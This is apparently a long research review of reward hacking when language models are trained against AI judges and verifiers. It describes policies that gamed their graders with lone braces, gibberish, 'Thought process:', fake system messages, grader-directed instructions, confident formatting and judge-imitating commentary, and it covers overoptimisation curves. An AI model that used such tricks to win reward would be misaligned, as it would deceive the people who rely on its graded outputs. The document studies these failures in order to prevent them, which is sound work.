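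A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which rules check every answer first and a small language model rechecks those the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the rules alone or a hybrid. The policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second checker and 55.0 with the rules alone.

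They then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning the small model for verification. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the policy trained with the improved verifier reached only 55.6.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a reference judge on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's scores did not, and towards the end they fell steeply. The reward rose because the policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long string of random characters. The same thing happened on two other datasets. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly worse than before training (36.4) and well below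 a policy trained with rules alone (41.4).

The surviving examples of the fine-tuned verifier's written reasoning show how it could accept a single brace as a correct answer. On one problem, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's response was just a brace. The verifier took the 0.3 from the reference answer, wrote that the response was "{0.3}", a set containing one number, and concluded that such a set is equivalent to the number itself. When the response was a page of random characters, the verifier only copied them out before declaring the response equivalent to the reference answer.

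Huang and colleagues went on to test 13 kinds of bad answer on 471 problems. Besides symbols and gibberish, they tried bare claims of correctness, fake system messages and instructions to the grader. These are some of the acceptance rates:

| Verifier | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Claim of correctness with a vague explanation | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
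| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The vague explanations followed the pattern "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" but listed no theorems. xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues think this leaves less for a bad answer to influence.

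Qwen2.5-72B did very well in Huang and colleagues' tests but very badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Different prompts probably explain much of the difference. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues used a prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. A model's false-positive rate under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

### Why the more accurate verifier was exploited

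The fine-tuned verifier was better at the task it was trained on. Its training examples came from a capable model's attempts at 1,000 problems, and the researchers kept the small model's judgements when they agreed with GPT-4o's. These examples could train the verifier to recognise equivalent forms of an answer. Few or none of them would have trained it to reject a lone brace, because a capable model doesn't answer a mathematics problem with a brace. The accuracy test also used real attempts, so it did little or nothing to measure whether the verifier would reject one.

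This result seems at odds with the acceptance rates above because those rates are averages over categories of strings. Fine-tuning raised the average for lone symbols only from 23.6% to 29.5%, and it halved the average for gibberish, which the policy also exploited. But when Lyu and colleagues retested the two verifiers on individual strings, the original accepted "{" on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned version on 63%. For "Thought process:" the rates were 37% and 61%. A policy needs only one string that works, so the highest rate for any single string matters more than the category average.

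Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, however, because both comparisons changed the prompt along with the model. Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned verifier a prompt that included the question and dropped the instruction to reject nonsense, and Lyu and colleagues kept each verifier's own prompt. Given how much the question mattered in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the prompt could account for part of the difference.

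The original model was also vulnerable because it accepted many bad answers, but the policy did not exploit this in that experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaws. As with rare keywords, training cannot reinforce a string that the policy never produces.

### When better formatting looked like better knowledge

The blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that exploited its judge while still writing full answers. Most of the answers were wrong, but they were in a format that the judge tended to accept. Su came across this reward hacking while trying to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing other abilities. The project tested four base models with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 training runs.

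In the run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO only on HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining several pieces of information. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, following a long grading prompt with worked examples, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Su also used GPT-4o to grade every model on 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which none of the models trained on.

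The policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Over the same few hundred steps, its judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump. A small model cannot learn hundreds of unrelated facts from questions about other things, so Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words.

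On a fixed sample at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 of 150 SimpleQA responses (31.3%) as correct, but about 40 of those 47 lacked the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all the responses contained it. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of responses, and 16.0% contained the reference answer. Correct paraphrases that word matching missed are unlikely to explain the gap, because for the untrained model the same check found the reference answer in 8.0% of responses, slightly more than the 5.3% that GPT-4o accepted.

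Su next asked GPT-4o to grade the same responses five more times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of responses got the same grade every time. This shows that the error was bias rather than noise, but regrading can't show what caused the bias.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points. To test whether formatting alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses from several models with headings and bullets, keeping the answers the same, and then grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the rewriting.

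| Qwen3-4B's training | Test questions | Judged correct before | After GPT-4o's rewrite | After GPT-5's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

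Rewriting the responses of the models that had not exploited the judge raised their scores by 7 to 17 points. If the rewriters kept to their instructions, the scores rose without the answers getting better. GPT-5's rewrites worked at least as well as GPT-4o's, so the gains did not come only from GPT-4o favouring its own wording. But both rewriters can produce far more correct facts than Qwen3-4B, and they may have added some. Su does not report running the word-matching check on the rewritten responses, which would have shown whether they did.

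Su argues that rewriting helped the exploiting model little because its formatting was already close to what the judge rewarded most. Three of the model's four results fit this explanation, with losses of two to eight responses out of 150 (assuming the HotpotQA sample was also that size), but GPT-4o's rewrite raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points. Formatting also doesn't explain all of the original jump. The exploiting model scored 26 points above the untrained one on SimpleQA, while rewriting the untrained model's responses added 12 to 15. The invented context may explain some of the rest, since it adds false content as well as structure. Removing the headings and context from the exploiting model's own responses would have been a more direct test.

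*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found GPT-4o to be one of the judges least affected by formatting. Five models compared pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds headings and bullets. Each judge's preference score could range from −1 (always plain) to +1 (always Markdown). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and GPT-4o +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, people chose Markdown 57% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. GPT-4o's near-neutral result on pairs doesn't guarantee that it grades single answers neutrally. Deciding whether one answer is correct is a different task from choosing between two, and seeing both versions makes it easier to notice that their content is the same.

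Su's account covers one run of one small model, and Su did not repeat the run with a different random seed. It also does not explain why judged accuracy was about 95% on the training curve but 31.3% on the final sample. Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no more exploitation in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt helped, because exploitation was already rare with the old one. It occurred in one of the 12 runs that used the question-answering judge, and at that rate there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in another 12 runs.

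## Why can training make wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right?

The judges that accepted "Thought process:" as a solution had been given the correct answer. Many tasks have no answer key, so the judge sees only the question and the response. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can score the response by how sound it looks. Relevant steps, tidy working and a definite conclusion make a response look sound, and a wrong answer can have all three. A judge that scores plausibility gives a convincing wrong answer the same reward as a correct one.

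In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge responses without an answer key. Human experts marked 1,200 responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning as right or wrong. The models then had to pick the right response from pairs of one right and one wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself, but only 0.30 on those it got wrong. When it was given a reference answer written by a person, its agreement on the questions it got wrong rose to 0.83. This is a problem for RLAIF because the questions a policy gets wrong are often ones that a judge of similar ability would get wrong too.

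### A model that graded its own arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on its answers to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged every answer without seeing the solution. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs instead of the group averages that GRPO uses, then made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The reference judge was a program that compared final answers with GSM8K's answer key and whose results were never used in a prompt or a reward.

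Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers to 1,319 test questions, and 20.9% of all answers were right. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% of all answers were right, averaged over three runs.

This happens partly because both answers in a training pair can be wrong. If only a fifth of answers are right and the training questions are about as hard as the test questions, all four answers will be wrong on at least 39% of training questions. A pair from one of these questions ranks a more convincing wrong answer above a less convincing one, so it can teach the model how to convince the judge but not how to get the answer right.

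Since the policy and the judge were the same model, the judge might simply have become more lenient during training. To test this, Zhou had the untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 test questions. The 4B judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The rate rose from 60% to 89% for Qwen3-14B and from 44% to 93% for Qwen3-8B, which went from the lowest rate of the three to the highest. The wrong answers that the 4B judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, so padding doesn't explain the rise.

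### How large the gap can get

Zhou's main measure is the gap between the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepts) and the policy's true accuracy. The judge accepts two kinds of answer: right answers that it doesn't wrongly reject, and wrong answers that it fails to catch. Writing FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects,

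pass rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

With the figures for Qwen3-4B on the full test set, this works out as follows:

| | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | 0.651 | 0.036 | 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507 |
| After training | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716 |

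The error rates in the second row come from the run with the smallest effect. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs. About 0.51 of that existed before training, so roughly two-thirds of the gap is the judge's ordinary error, and training added the remaining 0.23.

The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the false-negative rate cannot fall below 0, so the gap can never be larger than 1 − accuracy. With accuracy at 0.209, the maximum gap is 0.791, and the observed gap reached 93% of that. The bound must hold at any single moment, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but it could fail only if it is calculated from accuracy before training and training then lowers accuracy. The bound is more useful as a guide to where a large gap is possible.

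Two of Zhou's other experiments had much less room for one. In the first, the model reasoned step by step before answering questions from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The second used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
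| GSM-Plus, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

After a single training run with step-by-step reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, so it was still easy to fool. The gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA the gap was negative, meaning the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

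To find out whether the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the GSM8K training with the same algorithm and data but replaced the judge's verdicts with exact match. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 across three runs, and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's reward, the pass rate in this comparison rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the inflation came from the reward and not from DPO. Even a perfect reward added only three points of accuracy in this set-up, so the judge's reward didn't prevent a large improvement.

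### Errors that other judges accept

If the policy had learned only the quirks of one judge, a different judge should catch its errors. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to four other judges that were not used in training. The table also shows the share of right answers each judge accepted, since a judge that accepts everything would also accept more errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
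|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The increase was 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen models but only 9 to 15 for Gemma and Llama, so part of what the policy learned seems specific to Qwen. Llama had the smallest increase, but it also became worse at recognising right answers and ended up barely able to tell them from wrong ones.

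Earlier work on untrained models points the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check each other's solutions on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. An outside judge therefore helps, though in Zhou's experiment it didn't help nearly enough. (Panels of several judges come up later, with other changes to the judge.)

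Zhou also repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs. In three of them, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed little change. Qwen3-4B then judged the answers from three of the five runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% on two runs where Gemma's pass rate had risen, and was 31% on one where it had not. The same training procedure therefore produced errors that also fooled a second judge in some runs but not in others. Gemma's outputs grew longer in the runs where its pass rate rose, whereas the errors that Qwen got past its judge grew shorter, so the two policies probably learned to exploit their judges in different ways.

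People can be the second judge too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards from a model that imitated human verdicts. Human evaluators, who had three minutes per answer, accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it, while correctness barely improved. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. In a programming version of the experiment, which rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. A careful reader with the whole passage and no time limit would catch more wrong answers.

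### The objection that Zhou kept accuracy low

Zhou's main result depends on an unusual restriction. With its reasoning mode off, the model had to return only a structured record with two fields, the final answer and a trace of the working. If it filled in the fields in the order given, it had to state the answer before doing any working. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it works them out independently, so an accuracy of 20% is artificial, and no developer would train a mathematics model this way. Zhou argues that suppressing reasoning lowers accuracy while keeping the task and judge the same, and that a harder task or a weaker model would leave just as much room for error.

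The code-generation experiment supports part of this defence. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with its normal reasoning on. About 30% of the programs passed the hidden unit tests. When the same model judged the programs without running them, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones and 88.1% of the right ones. The formula gives a gap of 0.699 × 0.445 − 0.301 × 0.119, or 0.275, which matches the measured value. A judge can therefore be badly wrong about a model that is reasoning normally when the task is hard for that model.

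But Zhou measured that gap before any training, then added selection pressure by having the model write 16 programs for each problem and keeping the one the judge rated highest. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with sixteen, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. (The starting figure is lower than 0.275 because it counts programs whose verdicts were unreadable.) This selection is a reasonable stand-in for training, but it only chooses among answers the model already gives, so it can't show whether a policy in training would learn to program better or to write more convincing bugs.

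Google DeepMind has run the more direct test, training a model with its reasoning left on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without an answer key. In the baseline runs, where the judge was given only the model's solution, accuracy rose from a little below 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the true answers reached about 77%. The model trained on the judge's reward learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed and to insert commentary written as if it were the judge. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of responses by the time training was 30% complete. In a blog post of the same title about these experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that a model trained directly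 on the judge's reward learned to exploit it in every set-up they tried.

So the effect doesn't require artificially low accuracy. Unlike in Zhou's runs, though, training in the DeepMind runs made more answers right before it made wrong ones more convincing.

### When the judge's reward does teach something

The improvement can be very large. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own GSM8K answers without an answer key. The reward was based on the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30%, not far above Zhou's 21%, to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in runs rewarded on the true answers. It collapsed only after much longer training, as the policy filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this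 is the correct answer".

The outcomes most likely differed because Rentschler and Roberts let the model write out its working before the answer, so it could raise its score by solving the problems. The three-point gain from a perfect reward suggests that this was nearly impossible in Zhou's format, which left persuasion as the easier way to score higher. Low accuracy makes a large gap possible, but whether training produces one depends on whether persuasion is easier to learn than solving the problems.

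It also helps if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a proposed solution can be checked with simple arithmetic. With the most explicit of four grading prompts, Qwen2.5-7B improved by about 20% as its own judge, the same as when a program checked the answers. With the other three prompts, the model found ways to exploit the judge. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that scored higher than it did on integration problems (50% against 42%), and training raised that model's score to 67%. The judge didn't need to be the better solver here because an integral can be checked by differentiating, which is easier than finding it.

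Training on short factual questions gave a different result. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used in training accepted a model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the models had mostly memorised individual wrong answers. In Zhou's study, by contrast, the convincing errors also appeared on new questions. A possible explanation is that a policy can reuse the style of a worked solution on any problem, while a wrong name or date doesn't help with the next question. Yue and Vance's results fit this explanation, because when a grader rewarded long answers, the habit of writing them spread to new questions in all eight runs. A lenient judge still did some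 harm on trivia, since the policy never learned when to abstain. After training with such a judge, Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

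## How does the gap between proxy and true quality grow as training goes on?

In Google DeepMind's mathematics runs, accuracy rose by about six points and then fell, while in Zhou's GSM8K runs it hardly changed. The judge's score rose in both. Looking first at selection without training helps explain the difference.

### Picking the best of n answers

Zhou's selection of one program out of sixteen was an example of best-of-n sampling, in which the judge picks one of n answers. A larger n makes the judge more likely to pick an answer it overrates, much as longer training makes the model more likely to produce one.

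Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected score of about 2.50 but, by the formula for regressional Goodhart, an expected quality of half that, about 1.25.

Selecting the highest-scoring of n answers changes the distribution of outputs, even though the model's weights stay the same. The KL divergence from the original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for n = 16. The "plain" columns below show the results as n increases.

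| n | KL divergence | Score (plain) | Quality (plain) | Score (with trick) | Quality (with trick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.37 | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.00 | −2.00 |

In the plain case, the gap between score and quality keeps widening, but quality never falls. Quality falls only if answers with very high scores are worse on average than answers with moderately high scores. Errors with heavy enough tails can cause this, and so can a single trick. The last two columns assume that one answer in a hundred uses a trick, like the lone brace that fooled some verifiers, and that the judge gives such answers a score of 8 although their quality is −2. With 16 candidates, the trick appears in 15% of batches and is selected each time. With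 100 candidates, it is selected in 63% of batches. Quality peaks at about n = 11 and then drops below its starting level.

The judge is the same in every row. Before selection, its scores still correlate with quality at about 0.5, compared with 0.7 without the trick, and a random sample of 100 answers would include about one that used the trick.

### The experiment that measured the curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the founding experiment on this question in language models. Measuring true quality at many points in many runs would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those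 labels and kept the rest for testing. A small model then supplied the proxy reward, and the large model supplied the gold reward.

They raised the proxy reward in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting the gold reward to 0 at the start, they found that these curves fitted well:

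best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β controls how quickly that gain shrinks. They play similar roles in the other curve. Their values depend on both the reward model and the method.

The plain example above gives some reason for using the square root. In every row after the first, quality is between 0.91 and 0.94 times d, so it follows the best-of-n curve with α at about 0.92 and β at about zero. The β term represents effects missing from the plain example. Gao and colleagues interpret the terms in roughly this way, with α reflecting regressional Goodhart and β mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart.

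The formulas can also be used to find where gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, gold reward would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and would fall back to 0 when d is 5. The whole gain is therefore gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) with natural logarithms, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

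Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It seemed to become roughly proportional to d at larger distances. If we treat it as exactly proportional, with slope a, then the gap under best-of-n is

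gap = (a − α)d + βd²

The first part of the gap is the discount that appears even in the simple example. The second part grows in proportion to the KL divergence, so it is small early in training and dominates later. This describes the gap's growth only roughly, because the proxy reward deviated from a straight line enough to make predictions inaccurate.

Several things changed the curve:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes and only β shrank as the models grew, so the early gains were similar and the later losses smaller.
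- **Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help at all, while collecting four times as many did.
- **Size of the policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same too.

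Perhaps surprisingly, the larger policy did not exploit the judge sooner than the smaller one. But the comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so it's weak evidence about today's models.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and a tiny change in the right direction can matter a lot. KL divergence can therefore be used to measure optimization pressure within one method, but not to compare it between methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

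The main weakness of the experiment is its gold standard. The proxy model had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels, so the two may share blind spots that a person would notice. The paper also acknowledges that human labels can differ from what people want, which its set-up leaves out. Nevertheless, the rise and fall has appeared elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds it with best-of-n sampling from language models. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that as n grows, selection increasingly favours candidate actions whose predicted scores are too high.

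### The same curve without a reward model

Methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as the DPO that Zhou used, also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* when they trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. Their gold standard was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

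For each method, that share rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence did best after seeing only 25% of the data, then got worse. They peaked before finishing one pass through the data, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. But a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact form.

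Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall happens because preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. DPO treats the policy as its own reward model, in which a response's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it. The training data constrain only the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The best fit makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial environment with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the data.

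The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, but the two results can be reconciled because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues could describe how the peak depends on the reward model's size more cleanly than how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly

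σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the responses and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula takes the smaller of two limits. One is the limit on selection from the first example, where the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The other comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about the rest, since the theory treats every response's quality as independent. Even perfect use of the comparisons could do no better than choosing the best of those 2M, and the expected best of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Returns to more data therefore diminish steeply, and with p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also suggests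 optimising until K is about log(pM).

To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design at a larger scale, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M alone explained almost as much, at 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M fit significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The results are therefore good evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

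The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Its scores are right on average for whichever responses are selected with it, so optimizing it harder would never lower expected quality. A fall must come from differences between real reward models and this ideal, such as confident errors on unfamiliar responses. The experiments also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, without training a policy, and the preferences came from a model instead of people.

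Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay constant, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd × log(k) to the final gold reward. This reduces the β part of the damage but not the α part. But each new reward model can fail as fast as the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that predicted only a score recovered its agreement with the expert after each update, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time.

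### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation of the hump that doesn't require the judge to get worse during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every policy is then a point in a many-sided region, whose walls exist because no frequency can be negative. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so each can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases it fastest.

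In a two-dimensional example, a policy is a point in a square. Its position from west to east is the share of its answers that check their facts, and its position from south to north is the share that overstate their certainty. The judge gives one point for checking facts and one for overstating certainty, so the proxy increases fastest toward the north-east. True quality gains one point from checking facts and loses half a point from overstating certainty, so it increases fastest in a direction somewhat south of east. The angle between the two directions is about 72 degrees.

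Training moves the policy north-east until it reaches the east wall, where it checks the facts in every answer. It can't go further east, but it can still raise the proxy by moving north along the wall to the corner.

| Position | Checks facts | Overstates certainty | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| East wall | 100% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| North-east corner | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

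At first, the policy gains more true quality from checking facts than it loses from overstatement, so true quality rises. Once checking facts can't improve it any further, overstatement continues to lower true quality with no gain to offset the loss. The judge makes the same mistake throughout, but the earlier improvement hid its effect.

If the angle between the two reward arrows is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts away from the walls, true reward must rise at first. What happens when the policy reaches a wall depends on the wall's direction. If overstatement did not affect true quality, quality would level off at the wall, and if overstatement helped slightly, quality would keep rising. The smaller the angle between the arrows, the fewer walls can turn the policy's path in a direction that lowers true reward.

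During training, the policy reaches one boundary after another in the many-dimensional space of possible policies. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the policy always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy rises less per unit of distance after each boundary. As these gains shrink, true reward becomes more likely to fall. The researchers use this result to derive a rule for early stopping.

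The proofs cover environments with a limited number of situations and actions, and they assume that training follows the steepest route, which a language model's training does only roughly. They also put hard limits on the policy, whereas a KL penalty holds it back gradually. The geometric picture still fits the DeepMind runs, but nobody has measured the angles for a real judge and language model.

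### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simpler proxy that leaves out parts of the true reward will almost always score some worse policy above a better one. The paper calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy can still give the same expected reward to two policies that differ in true reward.

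In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because no plan that scores higher on this proxy is worth less to the owner.

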